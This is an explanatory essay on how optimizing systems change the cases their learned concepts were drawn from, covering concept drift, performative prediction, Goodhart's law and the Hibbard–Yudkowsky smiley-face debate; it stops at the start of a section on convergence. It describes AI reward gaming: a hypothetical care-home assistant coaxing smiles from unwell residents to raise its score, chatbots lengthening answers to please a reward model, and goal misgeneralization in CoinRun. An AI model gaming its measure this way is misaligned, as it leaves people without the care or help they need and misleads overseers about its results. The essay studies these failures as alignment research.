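# How an optimizer changes the cases its learned concepts came from

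## Learned concepts and the cases they are learned from

A learned concept is the rule a machine-learning system acquires from examples for classifying or scoring cases. Spam filters have learned concepts, and so do the models that developers use to grade a chatbot's answers for helpfulness. The intended concept is the category or value that the people supplying the examples have in mind. The learned and intended concepts can give the same results on every example but differ on new kinds of cases.

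A system that acts on the world to score well by its learned concept changes which cases exist, although new cases often arise for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, a news feed changes what its readers like, and a lender's rule changes how applicants present themselves. With a concept such as "well", "human" or "what people want", the system may change the people whose lives and judgements gave the concept its content. Computer scientists study parts of this problem as concept drift and performative prediction. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, encounter it when they ask how a system could learn human values.

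### Fitting a rule to examples

The usual method is supervised learning, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, set out as follows. There is an instance population: the cases that exist at a given time and from which examples come. Each case has features $x$, which the system can observe, and a label $y$, the right answer. Nobody has the whole population, so developers collect $n$ cases for which they know both. They choose a family of candidate rules $f$ and a loss function, which puts a cost on each wrong answer, and a program searches for the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample:

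$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The perceptron, a simple algorithm from the 1950s, gives every feature a weight and answers "yes" when the weighted sum of the features is zero or more. The weights start at zero. Whenever the sum for a training example falls on the wrong side of zero, or too close to it, the algorithm adds that example's features to the weights if the label was "yes" and subtracts them if it was "no". Modern networks have far more weights, but their training also consists of many small corrections.

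Developers care about the expected loss over the whole population, $R[f]$. Hardt and Recht write it as a tautology, $R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] - R_S[f])$. Training shrinks the sample loss, $R_S[f]$, but random sampling has to keep the difference in brackets, the generalisation gap, small. If every example is an independent draw from the population, an average over many examples will probably be close to the population average, much as a poll of randomly chosen voters is close to the vote. If the program picked the rule because it fits the sample, the argument must also account for how rich the family of rules is. It still assumes independent draws from the population, so it doesn't cover cases from anywhere else.

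*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a real startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but this was useless because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. The chapter also argues that clever use of the data cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. A system that receives only the pictures cannot distinguish this from no change. Learning a rule that works in both the old and new populations therefore requires some assumption about how the two are related.

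Values are harder to label than cats, so developers often ask people for comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. A person looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a predicted chance that the person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$:

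$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. This is supervised learning again, with the same limit on what it guarantees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference from preferences "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". Many reward functions fit the same comparisons but score other answers differently. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

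Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found that a reward model's gains on the dataset it was trained on do not always carry over to other datasets. They trained models on one dataset of helpfulness preferences and tested them on others. In one run, a model with 8 billion parameters learned from labels produced by a smaller model, its teacher. It beat the teacher by 0.33 points of accuracy on fresh comparisons from the same dataset and by 4.69 points on one unfamiliar dataset. On another, it fell 2.61 points below the teacher, even though the training included a penalty meant to help transfer. The datasets differ in their annotators' instructions as well as their prompts, so the test does not separate the effect of changing the cases from the effect of changing the labels.

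An experiment with a computer game shows the gap between learned and intended concepts more clearly. CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a chapter from a French AI safety centre's textbook, describes how an agent playing CoinRun earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but it did so by learning to go right, which always led to the coin in those levels. When researchers trained an agent with coins in random places, it learned to go for the coin.

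### What can move after training

The mix of cases can change, the correct label for a given case can change, and someone can change the system's own rule by retraining it. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), the standard survey of the field, illustrates the first two with a person who follows property news while looking for a flat. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses, the mix changes but the correct labels do not. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on dwelling houses stop being relevant.

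$P(x)$ is how common cases with features $x$ are, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how often those cases have the label $y$. A change in $P(x)$ alone is covariate shift, which drift researchers also call virtual drift. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ is concept shift, or real drift, whether or not $P(x)$ changes too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning under Concept Drift* that both change together in many applications. Gama and colleagues list several meanings of "virtual drift". It originally meant drift caused by data that omit something relevant, not by a change in the concept itself.

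The textbook remedy for covariate shift is to weight each old example by how much more common its kind has become. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, this works only if every kind of case in the new population had some chance of appearing in the old one. Otherwise the weight would have to be infinite. The type of covariate shift therefore matters. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" drift, where the data concentrate on part of the familiar range, from "expansionary" drift, where cases arrive from a region that the old data never touched. Concept shift is harder to correct, and in a bad case there is little to do except collect new labels and train again.

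The learned boundary separates what the rule puts into the category from what it leaves out, and it moves only with retraining. Usually, the system predicts, receives the true label some time later, and updates. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) adds another kind of change, "criterion drift", in which the algorithm begins to learn by a different standard while the cases and labels stay the same. Criterion drift affects learning in the same way as real drift, so developers have good reason to keep separate records of what they changed in the learner.

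### Shift from outside and self-induced shift

None of these terms identifies the cause of a change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift, or self-induced shift for short, for a change caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads also faces a shift, but one that would have happened without it. Self-induced shift can be of either statistical kind. A news outlet that promotes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes the mix of readers. Exposure to a fake story can also make it seem more accurate to the same reader, which changes the label.

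Even a system that only classifies can change the cases its concepts were learned from. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in trainers tend to default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy than before.

An optimizer goes further, since its outputs or actions are selected for their score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the word only for a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its effects, as a physical process that predictably moves some part of the world towards a small set of target configurations, from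 many starting points and despite disturbances. Flint's definition is more useful for describing the effect on the instance population, because a feed that training has tuned towards clicks will change its audience whether or not it searches internally.

Watching the data is not enough to distinguish self-induced shift from shift with an outside cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary drift detectors raise the same alarm for both, and proposes an experiment to tell them apart. For a trial period, the detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, "yes" for one range of a feature and "no" for another, and then swaps them. If cases become more common or rarer specifically where they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are changing the population. On simulated data, the method detected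 such loops more often when each trial ran longer, with false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs. The drawback is that some real cases get arbitrary predictions, which probably would not be acceptable in a hospital, though a lender might accept them for a week.

Self-induced shift need not be bad. A collision warning that works makes its own predictions false, and Krueger and colleagues count this as the desirable kind. (Whether a system has an incentive to cause shift is a separate question.)

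### The care home

In an imaginary care home with 1,000 residents, 500 are well and 500 are unwell. If 90% of the well residents and 10% of the unwell ones smile, then 450 well and 50 unwell residents smile, so a smiling resident is well 90% of the time. A system that learns "smiling means well" from these residents has made no mistake, because its sample is the whole population, its labels are correct, and no other rule based on smiling alone would be more accurate.

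The home now brings in an assistant and rewards it for residents' smiles. With jokes and coaxing, the assistant gets 400 more unwell residents to smile, but nobody's health changes.

| | Well, smiling | Well, not smiling | Unwell, smiling | Unwell, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| After | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

Now 900 residents smile, and 450 of them are well. Half of the residents who do not smile are also well, so smiling no longer indicates whether a resident is well.

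In the surveys' terms, this is concept shift, because the share of well people among those who smile has dropped from 90% to 50%. But nobody has changed their idea of wellbeing, and whatever makes residents well or ill still works the same way. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes the change better because it classifies drift by which causal mechanism changed. Wellbeing causes smiles, and the assistant has added another cause. In the paper's scheme this is structural drift, and it leaves the process that produces the label intact.

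The classification also depends on what the system records. Suppose it records whether the assistant prompted each smile. Unprompted smiles still indicate wellbeing 90% of the time (450 of 500), and prompted smiles never do (0 of 400). The change among residents who smile is then covariate shift, because a new kind of case has been added to the old ones. It looked like concept shift only because the system recorded too few features. A real concept shift remains among residents who do not smile. The share of them who are well has risen from 10% (50 of 500) to 50% (50 of 100), because the assistant got 400 unwell residents to smile. The old rule would still fail with the extra feature recorded. There were no prompted smiles before the assistant arrived, so no reweighting of the old examples could have shown what they indicate.

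If the assistant keeps the rule, its score is 900 instead of 500, but the number of well residents is still 500. Staff who use the rule to find residents who need care now find only 50 of the 500 unwell residents, down from 450. Any further effort goes into making the last 100 unsmiling residents smile, and once they do, the rule will label every resident "well".

Suppose instead that a doctor examines everyone and the system retrains on the true labels. It will correctly drop the smile and move to another sign, such as a finished meal. If 85% of the well residents and 15% of the unwell ones finish their meals, this sign is right 85% of the time. The assistant is now rewarded for empty plates. Once it has coaxed 350 more unwell residents into finishing, 425 people in each group do so, and the new sign's accuracy also falls to one half. Each rule was accurate when the doctor examined the residents,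 but failed once the assistant had changed their behaviour. The cycle would stop if retraining found a sign that the assistant can increase only by making people well. But retraining on the labels alone does not favour such a sign, since one that coaxing can fake may fit them just as closely.

If another assistant instead cures 400 of the unwell residents and the old smiling rates hold, 820 people smile, 810 of whom are well. This is also self-induced shift, but the rule still classifies 900 of the 1,000 residents correctly. If the home's staff judged the assistants by smiles, though, they would prefer the one that coaxes, because 900 residents smile with it rather than 820.

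An anchor is whatever keeps the meaning of a value concept fixed while the system that uses the concept changes the population it was learned from. In the care home example, the anchor was the doctor's examination, which we assumed was available, correct and beyond the assistant's influence. That may be close enough to the truth for "well" in a medical sense, but it is much less clear what could serve as an anchor for "what people want".

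## How new cases move or break a category

In the care home, the rule "smiling means well" stayed the same but stopped working when the assistant added a new kind of case, the coaxed smile. Adding cases can also move an old case from one category to another without changing the case itself.

### Categories as clusters

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, treats every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property, such as mass or volume. Birds form a cluster in this space, with robins and sparrows near the middle, penguins and ostriches further out, and Abraham Lincoln far outside it. Yudkowsky thinks people first see how the existing birds are distributed, then form a concept that roughly fits the cluster. No short definition fits it exactly. "Feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but Yudkowsky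 calls that objection nitpicking because the phrase only has to direct a listener to the right cluster.

If categories follow the distribution of existing things, anyone with enough power over what exists can change the categories. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, gives two examples in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (2021). In one, genetic engineers fill the world with "panguens", animals that live in cold climates, waddle on land and swim well. Most are mammals that bear live young, and some lay eggs but suckle their young, like the platypus. Panguens and penguins can all interbreed, and some of the many intermediate species differ from penguins only in a few details of anatomy. Anyone who sorted this world's animals by their properties would put penguins with the panguens, though a pedant might call them "bird-like panguens". The penguins themselves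 have not changed, except in which animals they can breed with.

It is harder to turn Lincoln into a bird. Bird-human hybrids would connect humans to birds, but Lincoln would still be close to the apes and therefore clearly a mammal. Killing all the apes and monkeys would help. Armstrong prefers to create hybrids between lizards and every mammal except humans. "Has a hybrid version with lizards" then becomes part of the natural definition of a mammal, and humans don't meet it. Lincoln, who died in 1865, is now a bird-human who shares some features with mammals. (One reader replied that penguins are birds because they descend from birds, which no later breeding can change.)

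### A boundary that moves past an untouched item

Armstrong compares this way of forming categories to unsupervised learning, in which a program groups unlabelled data. For example, if 100 items are at 0 on a line and 100 are at 10, the two groups that minimise the total squared distance between each item and its group's mean have means of 0 and 10. Each item belongs to the group with the nearer mean, so the boundary is at 5, and an item at 4 goes with the items at 0.

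Now add 300 items at 6. They are nearer to 10 than to 0, so they join the upper group and pull its mean down:

$$\frac{300 \times 6 + 100 \times 10}{400} = 7$$

The boundary moves to 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7. This is the best split, with a total squared distance of 1,200, compared with 2,700 if the sixes were grouped with the zeros. The item at 4 is now in the upper group, although its value hasn't changed.

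It takes just over 100 new items at 6 to move the item at 4 across the boundary. More of them would push the boundary further down but never below 3, so an item at 2 would stay in its group. A single new item at 100 does more damage. If it is added to the original 200 items, the best two groups are the 200 old items and the new item alone. The boundary is then at 52.5, so items at 0 and 10 are in the same group.

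If people label the zeros "no" and the tens "yes", a supervised learner cannot merge them, and unlabelled items at 6 need not move the boundary. But if the learner puts its boundary midway between the closest "yes" and "no", one "yes" at 6 would move it from 5 to 3, and the item at 4 would change category again. That change would at least follow from somebody's judgement about a case, whereas in pure clustering it follows only from how many items of each kind exist.

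### Good cuts of actual things, bad cuts of potential things

Armstrong imagines a superintelligence with the goal of making humans happy. Its programmers define a human as a featherless biped with broad flat nails, and a happy human as one who smiles and has raised levels of serotonin, dopamine, oxytocin and endorphins. These definitions work rather well for things that exist today, but a tiny toy robot with a painted smile and some hormones around its processor would also meet them. Armstrong concludes that the definitions are decent at picking out happy humans among things that exist but terrible at doing so among things that could exist, and that they become less useful as the AI gains the power to create those things.

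The accuracy of a definition is an average over existing cases, so a definition that would misclassify every possible toy robot loses no accuracy while no toy robots exist. It can have an error rate of zero and still be wrong about most of what someone could build. Objecting to "feathered flying things" as a definition of birds is nitpicking when a speaker wants to direct a listener to the birds, but it is fair when a machine will search for the easiest way to make something that has feathers and flies.

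Armstrong would instead start from the actual set of humans and have the AI extend that set cautiously, as people would. This is called concept extrapolation.

### Hibbard's happy machines

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. By 2003 Yudkowsky had objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such values. A mailing-list message from Hibbard (2003) preserves the exchange. The example later changed from mannequins to molecular smiley faces, and Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in *Magical Categories* (2008).

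The essay retells an old story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true. Army researchers wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. They trained it on half of a set of 200 photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test could not reveal this because the test photographs had the same flaw.

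"Tank" and "cloudy" both fit the photographs, and so do a great many other concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A concept sorts each image into "yes" or "no", which makes $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the concepts that remain, so a learner with no preference among them would have to see every possible image to identify the right one. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some concepts over others, a preference computer scientists call inductive bias. The learner's bias may not match what the user has in mind.

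Yudkowsky applies this to Hibbard's proposal. An AI is trained with smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. It later becomes a superintelligence and encounters molecular smiley faces. Some concepts that fit the training data count these as smiles, and others do not. People immediately reject the molecular faces, but only by using their own wishes about what the AI should do, which were not needed to classify the training data.

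The essay's other case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that bear on the question played no part in labelling the pictures. This problem is deeper than the one with smiley faces, where people know the answer but the examples fail to convey it. Technology created Schiavo's case before the people who supplied the examples had a settled answer to convey.

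Hibbard had already replied in 2006 to a draft of a book chapter that contained the smiley-face argument. In an email of 5 June, Hibbard wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that is more accurate than humans and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) adds that the scenario contradicts itself, because the AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

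In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in either picture shows whether it belongs under "smile". Greater intelligence therefore doesn't help, and even a planet-sized network would have learned the weather from the tank photographs. If the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, a network that learned to detect tanks would have looked just as stupid. Yudkowsky had also pointed out, in an email of 6 June 2006, that while the AI is weak it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, people's frowns are a handful of data points against a vast number of smiley faces. The 300 items at 6 had the same effect on a smaller scale.

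Hibbard made his best argument in an email of 15 June 2006, where he said that people agree very widely about what is human, and that an intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. This would supply the extra information that Yudkowsky says is missing. The argument works where a consensus exists and the system has access to it. Hibbard concedes that some cases are ambiguous, but his argument is less helpful for cases that the system itself creates before anyone has formed a view about them.

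By then Hibbard had also given up hard-wiring. A 2004 paper, quoted in the email of 5 June, proposes that the machine keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, because the world is changing, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". The recogniser would learn from the agreement of whichever humans it currently recognises. This design is circular, because if the recogniser drifts, the group of humans who correct it changes too. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky predicts that such an AI would mass-produce things that, by its own concept, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

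### What language models change

Hibbard was right that machines would learn to make such distinctions. Today's language models can easily distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy human. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett cited GPT-4, then a leading model, as evidence that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had suggested. He argued that GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person, so developers might use a later model's answers as a workable "human value function". By Barnett's account, MIRI's side replies that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty was always making it care about them. Barnett accepts that making an AI care is a separate problem but thinks MIRI had called both problems hard.

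Language models weaken Yudkowsky's example as evidence about where a boundary falls when new cases appear. Hibbard's machine was to learn from faces, voices and gestures. A language model learns from text in which people also discuss what smiles mean, when someone is dead and why a robot with a painted grin isn't happy. Human writing probably also includes many copies of the smiley-face argument, so that argument is a poor test of how a model handles something new. The models have much less relevant text to learn from when a case like Schiavo's first arises.

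A judge that correctly classifies the cases people think of may still fail under a search. If it wrongly answers "yes" for one candidate in a million, it will do so for about 1,000 in a billion. Few users would ever encounter one of these, but an optimizer looking for the easiest "yes" may well find one if fakes are easier to make than the real thing.

An optimizer also needs to know which cases are better than others, and models may match people less closely on this. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the categories that people use for 1,049 items with clusters derived from more than 40 language models. Every model agreed with the human categories better than chance, but most models' correlation with human judgements of typicality, such as how good an example of a bird a robin is, was below 0.2. The study measured how models group items, so a model might still give sensible answers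 when asked directly. But the results suggest that a model can put a category's boundary in roughly the right place and still order the cases inside it differently from people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that AIs will acquire strange drives that work in training but cause catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs. He is less worried than Yudkowsky, especially about AIs of intermediate ability. That seems reasonable, since a weaker optimizer reaches fewer unfamiliar cases.

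### The argument and its premises

Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's examples support a general argument:

1. A set of examples does not determine where a category's boundary runs beyond them.
2. Optimization produces cases in which a high score is cheap.
3. Those cases tend to lie where there are few or no examples.
4. Therefore a system that freezes its boundary will misclassify the new cases, and a system that refits its boundary will find that it moves.

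Examples never logically determine a category's boundary. But that is equally true for spam filters and for children learning the word "dog", and both manage, so the counting argument alone doesn't show that a learner will fail. How much trouble the undetermined boundary causes is an empirical question, which depends on how often the learner's inductive bias and people's own would lead them to different answers. The agent that learned "go right" instead of "reach the coin" shows that the two can diverge even after flawless training. Developers also can't check every case. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible reply to a prompt, which was feasible only because it limited replies to a single token, a word or piece of a word. The number of possible replies grows too quickly with length to do this for longer ones.

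Whether optimization finds cheap high scores depends on the kind of error in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure $M$ is the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected goal at a given score $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

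where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ are the variances of the goal and the error. If these are equal, the goal rises half as fast as the score. That is disappointing, but pushing the score up still helps. The result changes if huge errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the paper finds that $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the top scores, so selecting harder makes things worse. The paper suggests that this may happen to almost any algorithm deployed in a complex environment that it also modifies.

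Relative difficulty also matters. The care home's assistant coaxed smiles from residents because that was easier than curing them. If curing them had been easier, the same reward would have produced healthy residents. The premise is therefore plausible for "well" and "happy", which are hard to bring about and easy to imitate, and weaker for a goal such as winning at chess, where the rules make a win hard to imitate.

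The high scores that are easiest to reach are likely to lie far from the training examples. If fakes had been common in the training data, with correct labels, training would have lowered their scores, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that training had little chance to correct. Some classifiers also become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, it eventually stays within one region, where the class scores take the form $tVx + a$, with $V$ and $a$ fixed. The gap between the top score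 and the rest then almost always grows in proportion to $t$, and the network's confidence approaches 100%.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) remedies this defect by adding an extra class, in effect "none of these", and proves that this class comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. But both results concern inputs that can grow without limit, and images and text cannot.

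The care home is also a counterexample to the premise as stated. A coaxed smile differs from familiar smiles only in its cause, which isn't recorded. Its recorded features fall in the middle of the familiar range, so a "none of these" class would not catch it. The premise is easier to defend if "far from the examples" also covers unrecorded features, but then the system cannot always tell when a case is far from them.

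If the boundary in the clustering example is frozen at 5, the 300 new items at 6 go into the upper group. That is an error only if people would have put them elsewhere, which can't be determined from the numbers. Freezing the boundary therefore classifies 300 cases that nobody has considered. Refitting it classifies them the same way and also reverses the classification of the item at 4, which nobody had questioned. Hibbard moved from one option to the other between 2001 and 2004, and Yudkowsky objected to both.

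Refitting is sometimes right. People revise their concepts when they learn about new cases, and a system that kept an ancient Greek concept of death would be no use in an intensive care unit. Refitting becomes a problem when the optimizer has produced the evidence for the revision, either by flooding the population with cases or by influencing the people who label them. The dilemma therefore holds only under some conditions. An anchor such as the care-home doctor's examination would make refitting safe if the labels arrived before the damage was done. A system could also avoid both options by declining to act on unfamiliar cases, if it could recognise them.

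### Which failure is which

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can destroy the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used in its place.

| Type | What breaks the relationship | Example |
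|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors in the measure | The residents who smile most include some who are ill but cheerful by nature |
| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship does not hold | Toy robots and molecular smiley faces |
| Causal | The optimizer's own intervention changes the relationship | Coaxed smiles |
| Adversarial | Other agents with goals of their own exploit or alter the measure | Loan applicants who buy Oxford shoes |

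The regressional kind occurs even without new cases. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), someone picks basketball players by height alone, and the tallest are worse at basketball than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But it is the mildest of the four kinds, because someone who knows the size of the error can allow for it, as in the formula for normal errors above.

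Extremal failures fit the premise about distant cases best. Manheim and Garrabrant divide them into two kinds. In the first, the learner's model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the world works differently in the new region, so a rule can fail there even if it was correct for every case observed so far. Wind speed, for example, relates to height differently above and below a certain layer of the atmosphere.

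A causal failure can occur even when the optimizer understands the situation perfectly. If enough windmills are sited using a correct model of the wind, they will change the wind. Coaxing a smile is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which raises the measure without advancing the goal. *Magical Categories* ends with the grimmer possibility that even if Hibbard's AI had learned exactly what a human smile is, it might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Those would be real human smiles, so a more accurate concept of "smile" would not help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder possibility in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained on its scores then writes longer answers that are no better. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi report in *On the strength of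 Goodhart's law* that learning from causally structured data while ignoring that structure does lead the measure away from the goal.

The best-known adversarial case is the story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional kind hardly resembles what Goodhart described. The types can also overlap. In the care home, the assistant's coaxing is a causal failure if the assistant is merely the home's tool, but a cobra effect if it is an agent that the home rewards for smiles.

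Manheim and Garrabrant assume a fixed goal in all four types. They write it as a function of the state of the world, and the measure then diverges from it. This describes a frozen boundary well, but not the panguens. If a system relearns "bird" from whatever animals exist and takes the result as its goal, the measure and the goal move together. The system's own records then never show a gap between them, and only someone who remembered the old concept would notice that penguins no longer counted as birds.

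## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

A system is in a feedback loop if it relearns a category from existing cases while its outputs help determine which cases exist. Economists worried about such loops long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the reply, that a published forecast can still be correct, to 1954 papers by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. Suppose that a forecast and its outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A graph of outcome against forecast then crosses a square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal on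 which the outcome equals the forecast. A forecaster who publishes the number at that point will be right.

This argument covers one forecast of one number. A machine-learning model makes a separate, usually imperfect prediction for each person, and people may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a theory for this case in *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field.

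### The distribution map

Their main device is the distribution map, written $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. It takes a model with parameters $\theta$ and returns the population of instances that exists once someone deploys that model. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the bank's choice of model affects how many people default. The map can describe covariate shift, concept shift or both, without specifying a mechanism. It assumes that only the model changes the population, and that deploying the same model always produces the same population.

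Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on a case $z = (x, y)$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population that it produces itself:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the population. In ordinary supervised learning they appear only in the predictions.

Developers seldom know the distribution map. When a model's accuracy falls, they usually collect new data and retrain. In the idealised version that Perdomo and colleagues study, each round replaces the current model, $\theta_t$, with $\theta_{t+1}$, the model with the lowest average loss on the population $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$.

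A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population its own deployment produces, so retraining on that population returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the population its own deployment produces. In general, neither property implies the other.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can collect data under the deployed model, train a new model on them and see whether it does better on those data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality means comparing the model with every other possible model on the population that each would produce, and most of those populations have never existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. No other model does better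 on the data that a stable model produces, even if a quite different model would have a smaller loss once deployed.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Each case has a feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1, and an outcome $Y$, which is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that the chance of $Y = 1$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$. The actual chance is

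$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's own effect and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly outcomes follow predictions. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted chance.

Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model, cases with $X = 1$ have a 70% chance of $Y = 1$, so ordinary learning gives $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying this model raises the chance to 74%, and retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$. The next round gives 0.248, and the sequence converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. At that value, the predicted and actual chances are both 75%, so retraining leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

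The performative risk works out as

$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.333. To see how the optimum beats the stable model, split the risk into two parts. If the actual chance is $p$, even a perfect prediction of that chance has an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, because the coin is random. A wrong prediction adds the square of its distance from $p$.

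| Model | θ | Predicted chance when X = 1 | Actual chance | Loss from randomness | Loss from error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is the least accurate about the coin, overstating the chance by nearly seven percentage points. It has the lowest loss because this exaggeration makes the outcomes more predictable. For cases with $X = -1$, the chance moves the other way, from 25% under the stable model to 23.3% under the optimal one. If the two values of $X$ stood for two groups of people, the optimal model would make the gap between the groups' chances wider than the stable model does.

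### When retraining converges

The coin settles after a few rounds, but not every population does. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions, one on the population and two on the loss.

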